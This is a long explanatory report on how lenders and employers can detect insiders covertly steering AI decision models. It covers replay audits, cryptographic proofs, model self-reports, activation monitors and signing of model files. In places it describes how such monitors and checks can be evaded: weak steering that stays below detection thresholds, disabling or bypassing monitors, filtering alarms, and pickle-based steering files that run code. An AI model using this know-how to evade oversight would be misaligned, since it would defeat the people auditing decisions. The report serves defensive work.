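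The lender can reduce the problem by comparing applicants with similar credit scores and debts. In the example, the rates within each category would still be 40% and 14%, so the false alarm would disappear. But each category contains fewer people, and the lender can only adjust for differences it has recorded.

Comparing two decisions on the same application avoids the problem, because the applicant is the same in both. If the approved system gave repeatable answers and steering flipped 2% of them, a lender that replayed about 150 applications on a trusted copy would have a 95% chance of finding a flipped decision.

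### Bias aimed at a few people

Bias against a minority is hard to detect from overall approval rates. Suppose a tenth of applicants belong to some group, and steering lowers their approval rate from 27% to 17%. The lender's overall rate falls by only one point, and by the formula, the lender needs about 30,500 applications in each period to detect that. If it tests the group separately, it needs only about 265 applications from the group in each period, which it would get from roughly 2,650 applications overall.

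To do this, the lender has to know which group to test. If it tests 40 groups at the 5% level, it should expect about two false alarms even when nothing is wrong. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a score that counts only the part of a gap that chance cannot plausibly explain. A gap of 10 points with a margin of error of 8 points would count as 2, and the same gap with a margin of 13 would count as zero. The lender can use this score to rank groups for investigation, but a small group may score zero only because there is too little data.

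Some groups are too small for any result to prove bias. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculated how extreme a group's outcomes must be before a statistical test can reject equal treatment. If a system refuses 30% of people overall, six refusals in a group of ten are enough. If it refuses 90%, the group must have at least 35 members, even if all of them are refused. At that rate, ten refusals in a row would happen by chance 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and 35 in a row about 2.5% of the time.

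At Gemma's refusal rate of about 73%, by the same reasoning, about 12 members of a group would all have to be refused for the pattern to be statistically significant. If an insider harmed fewer people than that, the lender would have to examine the individual decisions, using its log of active settings or second answers from a trusted copy.

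## Replaying decisions on a trusted copy: the DiFR method

A lender can check a single decision by running the same application through a trusted copy of the model and comparing the answers. But even an untampered system can give different answers to the same application. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), short for "divergence from reference", describes a way to tell this ordinary variation from a real change. Adam Karvonen also co-wrote the hiring study on affine concept editing.

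### Why an honest system gives different answers

Computers round the numbers they add, so the order of addition can change the total. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. The order in which a language model's software adds depends on the type of processor, the serving program and how many other requests the server is handling. The resulting tiny differences can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied, and the model then generates every later token from a different text. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models received the same input 1,000 times, with random sampling switched off, and produced 80 different texts.

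Most chatbots also choose their tokens partly at random. The software computes all its "random" numbers from a starting number called a seed, so anyone who knows the seed can reproduce them.

An institution that runs its own model can also remove the rounding differences by using software that always adds numbers in the same order, which gives identical results on identical hardware. The auditor then only needs to check that the two answers are equal. DiFR is for the more common case where the live system and the trusted copy differ slightly in hardware or software.

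### Comparing tokens under a shared seed

For each candidate token i, the model computes a score ℓᵢ. The sampling software adds random noise and picks the token with the highest total:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the noise that the seed determines, and T is the sampling temperature.

The auditor gives the trusted copy the original prompt together with the live system's answer. The copy computes the scores at every position in a single pass, which is often three to five times faster than writing the answer anew. The auditor regenerates the noise from the seed, finds the token the trusted copy would have picked, and calculates the divergence:

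δ = z(trusted copy's token) − z(live system's token)

If the two tokens are the same, δ is zero.

In the toy loan decision from earlier, the approve-minus-deny margin was 0.8 without steering and −0.4 with it. Suppose the score for "deny" is zero, the temperature is 1, and the seed gives noise of 0.3 for "approve" and 0.6 for "deny".

| | Approve | Deny | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted copy | 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 | 0 + 0.6 = 0.6 | Approve |
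| Steered live system | −0.4 + 0.3 = −0.1 | 0 + 0.6 = 0.6 | Deny |

The divergence δ is 1.1 − 0.6 = 0.5. A rounding difference might move the margin from 0.8 to 0.79, which would not change the answer. Rounding could change the answer only if the two totals were nearly equal, and then δ would be about 0.01. The size of δ is therefore more informative than the mismatch alone.

The auditor caps extreme values of δ, averages the results over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold. To set the threshold, the auditor runs the approved model on every combination of hardware and software that the institution accepts and records how large the averages get.

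### Comparing compressed activations

Comparing tokens provides no evidence at positions where both systems pick the same token. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also compare activations, which differ even when the tokens match. Storing thousands of numbers per token would take a lot of storage, so the live system multiplies them by a random matrix and keeps only a few results as a fingerprint. The auditor computes a fingerprint the same way on the trusted copy and measures the distance between the two.

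In the toy model, steering changed the stream from (2, 1, 0) to (2, 3, −2). Projecting both vectors onto the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) gives 1.2 and −0.4, which are 1.6 apart. Projecting onto (1, 0, 0) would have missed the change, since it gives 2 both times. Several random directions are unlikely to all miss a change, because random projections roughly preserve the distances between vectors.

### Detection rates

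The researchers tested three open-weight models on 2,000 chat prompts. In most honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched the reference system's. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the match rate was about 99.9% on identical hardware and software, but 97% on one older type of processor and 95% with a different serving program.

They then made one change at a time. The table shows how many tokens the auditor needed for an AUC above 0.999 with Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models to audit. The AUC is the probability that a tampered batch of tokens scores higher than an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

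| Change | Tokens that still matched | Token version | Activation version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 93% | 300 | 2 |
| Stored context compressed to 8 bits | 96% | 10,000 | 16 |
| Wrong seed | 85% | 100 | Not designed for this |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 99% | Not reached at 10,000 | Not designed for this |

Detection takes more tokens if the auditor can tolerate only a few false alarms. With the false alarm rate limited to 1%, the token version needed about 1,000 tokens to detect the 4-bit compression almost perfectly.

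Averaging can hide rare changes. In another test, the researchers made the sampler choose at random between the two most likely tokens 1% of the time. The average divergence did not reveal this change in Qwen3-30B-A3B, but a score that counted only the most extreme gaps detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens. An auditor looking for a few steered decisions should likewise examine the largest gaps individually.

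### Would replay reveal steering?

Karvonen and colleagues did not test DiFR on steering, and no one appears to have published such a test since. We can therefore only infer that it would detect steering, but the inference is fairly safe when the steering is strong. A vector that turns an approval into a refusal has to change the model's scores, and replaying the decision on an unsteered copy measures that change. In the mortgage experiment, the vector changed the activations by about 40% of their size, which should be easy to detect with a fingerprint taken after the steered layer.

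Lending decisions differ from chat in ways that affect the method. If the model answers with one word, it takes 300 decisions to produce 300 tokens. The researchers also did not test constrained decoding, which the mortgage experiment used to limit the model to certain replies.

The auditor could also be misled if the model writes out its reasons before its decision. The trusted copy is given the live system's text, so if steering has already produced the sentence "the applicant's income is unstable", the copy may well also predict "deny" as the next word. The divergence would then be in the reasons rather than in the decision. To find out what the approved model would have decided, the auditor should also have the copy process the application from the beginning.

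A valid fingerprint shows that the approved model could have processed a given text, but not that it wrote the text. This weakness matters more with an insider than with a provider trying to save money. A provider serving a cheaper model would also have to run the approved one to produce valid fingerprints, which would eliminate the saving. An insider who wants to bias a decision does not care about the cost of computing. Fingerprints should therefore supplement a comparison of the decisions themselves.

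The choice of layers to record also matters. In *TensorCommitments*, Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) tested TOPLOC, an earlier method that takes fingerprints only at the last layer, and found that it missed some changes made in early layers. TOPLOC detected 82.6% of their attacks, which included random noise and altered prompts. Their own method commits the server to its activations at every layer and then checks a selection. It detected 96.0% of the attacks and added about 1% to the server's running time. These results are a good reason to record more than the last layer, although they come from the developers of the competing method, and random noise is not a steering vector.

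### How many decisions to replay

If tampering changes 2% of a lender's decisions and replay reproduces the honest ones exactly, the chance that 150 random replays include no changed decision is

0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.048

which gives the 95% chance of detection mentioned earlier. As a rule of thumb, the lender needs three divided by the share of changed decisions, so a share of 1% would take 300 replays.

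This calculation depends heavily on exact replay. Suppose honest decisions fail to match 1% of the time, so that tampering raises the rate to about 3%. A single mismatch would then be weak evidence of tampering, because 150 honest replays would produce at least one mismatch 78% of the time. If the lender raised an alarm at five mismatches, it would have a false-alarm rate of about 2% but would detect the tampering only 47% of the time.

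It can recover much of the lost power by ignoring mismatches that were near-ties. In the toy model, steering flipped the decision for every applicant whose margin was between 0 and 1.2, while rounding flips only those within perhaps 0.01 of the cut-off. Ignoring mismatches with margins below 0.1 would remove nearly all those caused by rounding and, if the applicants' margins are evenly spread, only about a twelfth of those caused by steering.

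Random sampling is unlikely to catch an insider who targets only a few people. If 5 decisions out of 10,000 are changed, 150 random replays have only a 7% chance of including any of them. For a 95% chance, the lender would have to replay about 4,500. If only one decision were changed, it would have to replay 9,500.

A lender should therefore choose some of the decisions it replays by what is at stake. Replaying every contested refusal would catch steering against applicants who complain, but not steering in an applicant's favour, because nobody appeals against an approval. To catch favourable steering, the lender could replay its largest loans, loans that default early, and decisions made shortly before or after someone changed the serving stack.

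Many lenders could replay every decision. The average US mortgage lender receives about 2,800 applications a year. If each took 5,000 tokens and computing cost $3 per million tokens, in line with the "few dollars" that Karvonen and colleagues mention, replaying them all would cost about $42 a year. A separate machine and someone to investigate the mismatches would cost more. Sampling is more relevant to an employer or card issuer that makes millions of decisions.

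### What to keep, and who holds the copy

Replay is possible only if the institution kept the right records when it made the decision. It needs the exact text the model received, including the system prompt and any retrieved documents, and the seed and sampling settings. It also needs the type of hardware and the versions of the weights, adapters, steering settings and serving software. A manifest can supply the versions. The institution needs both the model's output and the decision the applicant received, since someone could have altered the answer in between. It should keep all this for as long as record-keeping rules require or the applicant can contest the decision.

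A replay can wrongly suggest tampering if it omits a detail of the original setup. When Karvonen and colleagues checked five public services running Llama-3.1-8B, two that diverged from the reference were using an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explained much of the difference.

A lender that also keeps the model's scores could find steering that lowered an applicant's margin without changing the decision. *IMMACULATE* (2026), an auditing system for commercial language models, logs these scores at every token choice and gives the user a cryptographic commitment that prevents the provider from altering them later. The logs take about 1 KB per token, even for the largest open-weight models.

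Replay is reliable only if different people control the live system and the trusted copy. An insider who controlled both could load the same steering vector on each, and every replay would match. Someone who could edit the log could change the records to hide a mismatch. Internal audit or an outside firm should therefore control the copy, load the approved files itself, and choose which decisions to replay after they are final. The engineers who run the live system should not be able to write to the copy or the log. If the institution has approved a steering edit, the copy must apply it too, or every affected decision will look tampered with.

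A bank that licenses a closed model cannot hold a copy, because the provider does not release the weights. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes one solution. The provider records and hashes the activations at the boundaries between blocks of layers. The customer then picks a block and recomputes it inside protected hardware, without being able to read the weights. A vector added inside that block should produce a mismatch, although this too is an inference from the design.

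### Statistical tests that need no seed

Other tests compare many answers from the live system with many from a reference model, without reproducing individual answers. In model equality testing, the auditor collects about ten answers per prompt from each and checks whether the two sets could have come from the same distribution. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, reports a median detection rate of 77.4% for this method across a range of changes. The method is the only check of this type in the survey that a customer can run without the provider's help. But with a closed model, the customer has no reference weights and can only compare the service's current answers with its past ones.

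A newer test, in *One Token Is Enough* (2026), compares the distribution of one-token answers with that of a deployment the customer already trusts, such as the developer's own service. It needs neither weights nor seeds, and uses at most a few hundred output tokens per audit. The paper also considers providers that recognise the test prompts and send only those to the proper model. An insider could do the same with test applications, so a test is more convincing if it looks like ordinary business.

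Some of these tests are easy to fool. Karvonen and colleagues tried a simple one that measures how improbable the answers are under the reference model. When they adjusted a compressed model's temperature to bring its average score back to the honest value, the test did hardly better than chance. The seeded version still detected the compression.

These tests are weak at catching insiders mainly because they examine the service as a whole. *API-TAIL*, the test for partly substituted models, becomes much less reliable as fewer answers change. With 200 short answers from a Qwen model, it detected an older model 73% of the time when that model wrote a quarter of the answers, 33% when it wrote a tenth and 9% when it wrote a twentieth. A seedless test therefore can't substitute for replay when an investigator needs to know what happened to one applicant.

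### Cryptographic proofs of the computation

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust whoever reruns the model. The operator publishes a commitment to the approved weights and gives each answer a proof that those weights produced it from the given input. The customer can check the proof without running the model. If the operator added a steering vector, the answer would no longer follow from the approved weights and the input, so the operator could not prove it unless the agreed computation included that vector.

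Until recently this was far too slow. In 2025, Karvonen and colleagues called such proofs impractical, citing an estimate that zkLLM, a 2024 system, would take 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain that AI chips are built for low-precision arithmetic, while proofs require exact arithmetic on much larger numbers. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value in the computation.

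FlashProve and Sable, both released in November 2026, are much faster. Anthropic presented FlashProve in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), and Sable is by Solberg (2026) of MoonMath.ai. The figures below come from Solberg and from Xia and colleagues, and the systems ran on different hardware.

| | zkLLM | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights, of which each token uses 16 billion | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights |
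| Tokens processed per second | 2.6 | About 111, in batches | 44 |
| Size of proof | Under 0.2 MB | 18.8 MB | 141 MB |
| Hides the weights | Yes | Yes | No |
| What a proof covers | One pass through the model | One output token by default | Every output token |

Proving still takes much longer than running the model. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, reports that FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as processing a prompt on a standard server. But the computing cost is small compared with the value of a mortgage decision. At 6.4 cents per 4,096-token request, Sable would cost a lender with 2,800 applications a year about $180 annually. FlashProve checks one token by default, which could cover a one-word decision but would be a poor fit for a long report.

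For lending, the bigger obstacle is that both systems' proofs cover a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 picked the same token as the original at only 86.3% of positions. A bank would have to test and approve that version as a separate model, and make its decisions with it, before the proofs applied to its applicants. Sable's proofs also gradually leak the weights, so the system suits open-weight models.

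Song's own system avoids the whole-number version by proving a random sample of the model's ordinary computation, but it tolerates some tampering. At the default settings, it accepts an answer even when just under half of the tokens break the agreed sampling rule, and Song excludes small changes to the output from the guarantee. These limits are reasonable if the concern is a provider saving money by running a cheaper model, but an insider may need to change only one word, such as "approve", to change a decision.

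## Can a model report that it is being steered?

Replay and cryptographic proofs need a second computation, which usually comes after the decision. It might also be possible to detect steering while the model runs, either by asking the model directly or by examining the pattern of its activations. Neither check needs a trusted copy of the model at the time of the decision.

### Training a model to detect steering

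In *Steering Awareness* (2025, revised March 2026), Rivera and Africa trained seven open-weight models to answer questions such as "Do you detect any injected thoughts?" They used 500 concepts, from "apple" to "courage". To make a vector for each concept, they recorded the model's activations on "Tell me about" followed by the concept, then subtracted the average activations for 152 everyday words such as "table". They added this vector at the last token of the prompt, about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers, and trained an adapter to make the model name the concept. An eighth of the training examples had a random vector instead, and another eighth had none. In both cases the correct reply was that there was nothing to detect.

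The researchers then tested 121 concepts that had not appeared in training. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, reported 95.5% of the injections and named the concept in 71.2%. Four others reported between 85% and 95%, but DeepSeek 7B reported only 50.0% and Llama 3 8B 43.3%. Before training, no model had reported more than 8.1%.

None of the seven raised a false alarm in this test. But each trained model was tested on only 125 clean prompts, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 2.4%. In a separate test of where in the prompt the injection occurred, Gemma 2 9B raised false alarms on 4% to 6% of clean prompts.

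### Why weak steering escapes detection

Rivera and Africa treat steering as a signal that a detector has to pick out from the ordinary variation between prompts. The signal-to-noise ratio is

SNR = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

Here α and v are the steering strength and vector, and Σ describes how much the activations vary, separately and together, across ordinary prompts. If the numbers in the residual stream vary independently, this becomes

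SNR = α√(v₁²/σ₁² + v₂²/σ₂² + …)

where σ₁ is the standard deviation of the first number, and so on. A push is easiest to detect if it changes numbers that normally vary little.

The steering vector in the toy loan decision was (0, 1, −1). If the second and third numbers both have a standard deviation of 1, a strength of 2 gives an SNR of 2√2, or about 2.8. The best possible detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would catch 18% of steered cases at a strength of 1, 69% at 2 and nearly all of them at 4. Gemma 2 9B showed a similarly steep rise, from 0% at a strength of 0.5 to 56% at 1 and 94% at 2.

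Weak steering can still change decisions. At a strength of 0.2, the toy vector lowers each applicant's margin by 0.12, which is enough to refuse those whose margins were just above zero. The same detector would catch about 2% of these cases, hardly more than its false-alarm rate. Even that estimate favors the detector, because the formula unrealistically assumes that the insider's vector is known in advance.

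### Vectors made by other methods

The trained models responded to certain directions rather than to disturbances in general. Rivera and Africa built vectors for the same concepts by other methods, scaled them all to the same length, and measured their cosine similarity to the kind used in training. Gemma 2 9B reported 89% to 96% of the vectors with similarities of about 0.8 or more, 64% of those at 0.7, and at most 9% of those from three methods with similarities below 0.3. It reported none of the random vectors.

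The models failed here partly because the researchers had trained them to ignore random vectors. Training on a wider range of examples might help. But a detector whose success depends on the vector's direction is a weak defence against an insider, because the insider chooses the vector.

These models also might not react to a vector like the one in the mortgage experiment. All the training vectors had the same average of everyday words subtracted from them, so they may share a component that helps the models recognise them. A vector that contrasts two sets of names would lack that component.

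### Lower scores and easier steering

The training also made the models worse at other tasks. Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 73.9% to 51.1% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and from 82.8% to 13.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Running the adapter at 90% strength kept detection intact but raised the scores to only 58.0% and 33.2%. The Qwen models' scores fell less. A bank could limit the harm by loading the adapter only for the detection question and removing it when the model makes decisions, though nobody seems to have tested this.

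Models that could report steering were also easier to steer. On 150 factual questions, Rivera and Africa pushed five models towards a particular wrong answer. The versions trained to report steering gave that answer 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the originals, partly because strong steering made the originals incoherent. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's replies made no sense, while the trained version stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. Training also weakened that model's safeguards. Without any steering, it complied with 23% of harmful requests, up from 1% before training.

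So a model could report the steering and still refuse the applicant. The report would help only if a person or other software stopped the decision.

### Models without special training

Most banks would start with an ordinary model. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first released by Anthropic in 2025) tested several versions of Claude. The prompt told each model that researchers could inject "thoughts" and asked whether it detected one. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time. None of the production models raised a false alarm in 100 trials.

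The model usually denied that a weak injection had occurred. Some replies denied an injection while plainly showing its effect. After Lindsey injected "ocean", one such reply added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". The explanation in the prompt also mattered. When Lindsey left it out and just asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 replies suggested any awareness of the injected concept.

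Models are even less likely to volunteer that someone is interfering. Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, replaced every "the" with an unrelated word while 19 open-weight models were writing their answers. The models reported a swap in fewer than 0.1% of replies. When they mentioned the odd word, they typically attributed it to a typo, a joke or a mistake by the user. Yet all 19 models' next-word predictions became less certain after the swaps. The benchmark tested tampering with text, which is easier to see than steering.

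Other researchers have found ways to make the same models report steering more often. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a follow-up with Anthropic co-authors, found that features in the later layers of Gemma 3 27B promote "no" as the default answer, and that an injection has to suppress them before the model will say "yes". Removing the internal direction behind the model's refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, but also raised false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Adding a trained vector worked better, raising detection of concepts not used in its training by 75 percentage points with no false alarms. Adding that vector is also steering, so a bank that used it would have to approve and protect it like any other steering vector.

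*Latent Introspection* (2026) removed the steering before asking the model whether it had been steered, so the model could rely only on traces left in its stored context. With a prompt that explained how such traces might arise, the model detected 39.9% of injections, with 0.8% false alarms. The same order would suit a lender, which could ask the model after it makes a decision.

These rates were measured with different steering strengths, prompts and scoring rules, so they are only roughly comparable. The last two rows of the table show results for the best specially trained model and for a test with images, described below.

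| Study | Model and condition | Injections detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | About 20%, all correctly named | 0 in 100 trials |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 0% |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | The same, with the refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| *Latent Introspection* | A Qwen model, with the mechanism explained | 39.9% | 0.8% |
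| Rivera and Africa | Qwen 2.5 32B, specially trained | 95.5% | 0% |
| Image test | Gemma 3 27B, blank image | 44.7% | 0.3% |

The image test is the closest of these to real work, because it varied how much else the model had to process. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a model while it looked at a picture. Gemma 3 27B reported 44.7% of the injections when the picture was a blank grey square, but only 15.3% when it showed an unrelated object. A model reviewing a loan file has far more to process than one looking at a blank square, so it may also report fewer injections.

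The size of the push affected detection too. The 44.7% came from a push of 20% of the activations' size, and the model usually missed pushes of 10%. The push in the mortgage experiment was about 40%, but an insider who wanted to change only borderline decisions could use a smaller one.

### Doubts about the self-reports

An injected vector might simply make a model more inclined to say "yes". *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found this effect in Llama-3.1-8B, where the injection raised the score for "yes" as much on questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater?" as on the question about injected thoughts. Lindsey found no such shift in Opus 4.1, and Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found none in Gemma 3. A bank would have to run control questions on its own model to check for this bias. A bias towards "no" would be worse, because a vector that pushes a model towards refusing loans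 might also make it answer "no" when asked whether it is being steered.

The published rates may also overstate how often models detect steering. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), which tested 821 concepts on two of the largest open-weight models, left incoherent replies out of its detection rates. That is reasonable in a study of introspection, but a bank would want to treat an incoherent reply as a warning.

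The most thorough negative result comes from *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026), which reports more than 78,000 measurements on eight open-weight models. The models' answers distinguished altered runs from unaltered ones with an AUC of 0.5007, no better than guessing. On the same test, a model trained to report steering correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones. The eight models had at most 15 billion weights, so the result may not hold for larger ones. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

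Ferrara also found that the activations contained the missing information. A linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations, detected the change with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another. An institution may therefore learn more by reading the activations than by asking the model about them.

### Monitors outside the model

In theory, steering should leave something for such a monitor to find. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under realistic assumptions, steered activations almost surely differ from those of every possible prompt. A model has a finite number of possible prompts, which produce isolated points in the space of activations, and adding a steering vector almost always moves the activation to somewhere between those points. The proof does not establish how far away the nearest point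 is. A real monitor has data from only a sample of ordinary prompts and has to accept new ones, so it can miss a small difference.

Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, built a monitor that learns the normal path of activations from layer to layer. It works in three steps:

1. For each input, the software calculates the cosine similarity between the activations at each layer and those at the next.
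2. An algorithm called an Isolation Forest learns the usual pattern of these similarities from clean examples. It divides the data at random, again and again, and treats a case that it can separate from the rest in a few divisions as unusual.
3. The researchers set an alarm threshold on a second set of clean examples. The monitor flags any later input that is more unusual than that.

Suppose the stream in the toy model was (2, 1, 0.2) one layer before it became (2, 1, 0). The two vectors have a similarity of 0.996. Steering at a strength of 2 changes the second vector to (2, 3, −2), and the similarity drops to 0.71, which would stand out. Steering at a strength of 0.2 changes it to (2, 1.2, −0.2), and the similarity is 0.98, which might well fall within the normal range.

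In an image-search model, the monitor detected 1,386 of 1,500 steered cases (92.4%) and raised false alarms on 9.93% of unsteered ones. In Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images, it detected all 500 steered cases, with a false-alarm rate of 2.6%. The steering in these tests acted at a single layer and had strong effects, such as making the model refuse to answer. Briglia and colleagues acknowledge that weaker or more gradual changes would be harder to detect.

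*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) describes a second monitor, which measures how much a model's activations change between layers and compares this with 200 clean examples. The monitor runs inside the serving software, slows the model by less than 0.1%, and produces its result before the model writes its first token. Its average false-alarm rate was higher than the first monitor's, between 12.5% and 15.7% depending on the model. Min and colleagues tested it on hidden behaviours planted in training and on malicious prompts, but not on steering by an insider.

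The monitor missed about 77% of the attacks in two cases. In both, the model also misbehaved on clean inputs, so normal and abnormal activations looked alike. An insider could cause the same problem if the steering was already active when the bank collected its clean examples, because the monitor would learn to treat steered activations as normal. The bank should therefore calibrate the monitor on a trusted copy of the model.

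A monitor does better if the defender knows which direction to watch. *SteeringFrames* (2026) steered a model through small changes to its input images and measured how far the activations moved along chosen directions. At a 5% false-alarm rate, watching the actual steering direction caught 91% to 100% of cases, while watching random directions typically caught 6% to 49%, depending on the behaviour. A lender cannot know which direction an insider will choose, but it could watch the ones that worry it most, such as the average difference in activations between two groups of names.

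Such a monitor could also detect tampering with an approved steering edit. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026), monitors learned to distinguish adding a particular vector from subtracting it, which could reveal that someone had reversed a bias correction.

### Using the alarms in a bank or employer

Nobody appears to have tested either approach on steered credit or hiring decisions. Most of the self-report studies injected conspicuous concepts unrelated to the conversation, such as "bread" or "constellations". Doubt about an applicant is a normal part of a loan assessment, so a model may be less likely to report a vector that slightly increases it. The detection rates above are therefore probably too optimistic for this kind of misuse.

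False alarms are manageable. A lender with 2,800 applications a year would get about 73 false alarms a year at a rate of 2.6% and 278 at 9.93%, and it could check each one by replaying the application on a trusted copy of the model. A lender of that size could replay every decision anyway, so the monitor's main benefit would be speed, since it can hold a suspicious decision before it reaches the applicant. For an employer that screens a million résumés, the monitor would also help to choose which ones to replay.

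Counting a monitor's alarms across many applications can reveal steering that individual alarms cannot. Suppose a monitor flags 3% of ordinary applications and 10% of slightly steered ones. It would miss most of the steered cases, but 500 steered applications would produce about 50 alarms instead of the usual 15. A change in who was applying could also cause this rise, just as it could shift approval rates, and steering a single application would not noticeably change the count.

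Alarms are useless if they go only to the person doing the steering. A model's self-report is text, so the engineers who run the system can filter it out before anyone else reads it. The institution should send alarms directly to staff who do not answer to those engineers, such as internal auditors.

The same engineers may also be able to disable the monitor. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) describes a plug-in for the serving program vLLM that can steer a model and record its activations. A configuration sets the steering vector, strength and layers, and the operator can override it for a single request. Someone with permission to change that configuration could probably turn off the recording too, or move it to a layer before the steering starts.

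Asking the model whether it is being steered has a similar weakness. If the bank asks in a separate request, an insider could leave that request unsteered, and the model would truthfully answer that it detected nothing. The bank should ask in the same session that handles the application. It should also require a monitor reading for every decision and treat a missing reading as an alarm.

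## Signing and attesting the model, its steering files and the serving software

An engineer who can reconfigure a monitor can also switch it off, so an institution needs evidence of what is running that its own engineers cannot fake. Cryptographic signing provides this for files, and attestation provides it for running machines. The full chain of checks has six links:

1. A hash gives each file a fingerprint.
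2. A digital signature shows who approved the fingerprint.
3. Verification at loading compares the files on the server with the signed fingerprints just before the software uses them.
4. Measurement takes fingerprints of the software itself as the machine starts.
5. Remote attestation sends the measurements to another computer, with a signature from the machine's hardware.
6. A public log keeps a permanent record of signatures or approved measurements, so that nobody can add one secretly.

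Free software already handles the checks on files. The checks on running machines need processors built for the purpose.

### Signing the files

A hash doesn't show who approved a file. An insider who can edit both the weights and the list of approved hashes can replace the old hash with a new one. A digital signature on the list prevents this. The approver computes the signature from the list with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Nobody can produce a valid signature for an altered list without the private key.

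The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, published a standard for signing models in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that OMS treats a model as a bundle of files, which can include weights, configuration files, tokenizers (which split text into tokens) and datasets. OMS lists each file with its hash and signs the whole list once. An insider therefore cannot combine approved weights with the configuration of another version, even if both were once approved. The signature is in a separate file, so signing does not change the model.

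To verify a model, the software checks the signature, recomputes the hash of every file and compares the results with the list. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), an industry paper, recommends doing this immediately before loading the model from disk into memory. If the software checks only at download, someone with access to the disk could replace a file afterwards. The paper also recommends signing the model at the end of training and again at publication, because an insider could tamper with it in between.

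A steering vector can be another file in the bundle. Its strength and layer need protection too, so they should be in a configuration file on the signed list. If the serving program reads the strength, α, from a database instead, the signature does not cover it, just as Two Sigma's lock on its code did not cover the parameters. OMS has a section for custom annotations that might eventually hold the strength and layer, but the standard did not yet support such annotations when it came out.

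The loader also has to reject files that are not on the list. Otherwise someone could add an extra adapter beside the approved files, and every listed file would still pass. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests that model-hosting sites reject such additions, and a bank's loader could do the same.

Adoption is growing, mainly among companies that distribute models. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF reports that Google's model-sharing site Kaggle has integrated the standard and tested a prototype that signs models automatically on upload. Red Hat's *Release Notes* describe a tool for validating signed models on its server platform. But the package page for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the main implementation, labels it "alpha", and that version was still the latest in May 2026.

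NVIDIA's signature covers only the model as NVIDIA published it, so a bank that adds its own prompt, adapter or steering vector has to sign the combination.

### The audit of eight steering libraries

Yan and colleagues audited eight common steering libraries in October 2026 and found that none uses signatures, hash checks or logs. None verifies who supplied a steering file or limits how strongly it can steer the model, and all eight give plugins access to every layer.

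In four of the libraries (steering-vectors, pyreft, vLLM-Lens and EasySteer), a steering file could also run its own code as it loaded. Some steering files use pickle, a Python format that can contain instructions as well as numbers. An insider with permission only to supply vectors could use such a file to do anything the serving program can do. All the libraries except llama.cpp also gave plugins access to other files on the machine. A bank can stop steering files from running code as they load by accepting only formats that hold just numbers. The Coalition for Secure AI gives a ban on pickle files as an example of a deployment rule.

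Yan and colleagues also showed that a malicious steering file could tilt a model's commercial recommendations while still doing its advertised job. They propose a defence that suppresses unusual changes to the activations while the model runs, and report that it cut the attack's success rate by 80% "under the evaluated configuration". The paper gives no table of results for the defence and no figure for how often it would disrupt a legitimate vector. Even if the 80% figure is right, about a fifth of the successful attacks would still work. A lender knows which vectors it has approved, so it can apply a simpler and stricter rule and refuse to load anything without a valid signature.

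### Measuring the running software

Signed weights, like a matching hash, do not prove that nobody touched the activations, and altered serving code can skip the verification altogether.

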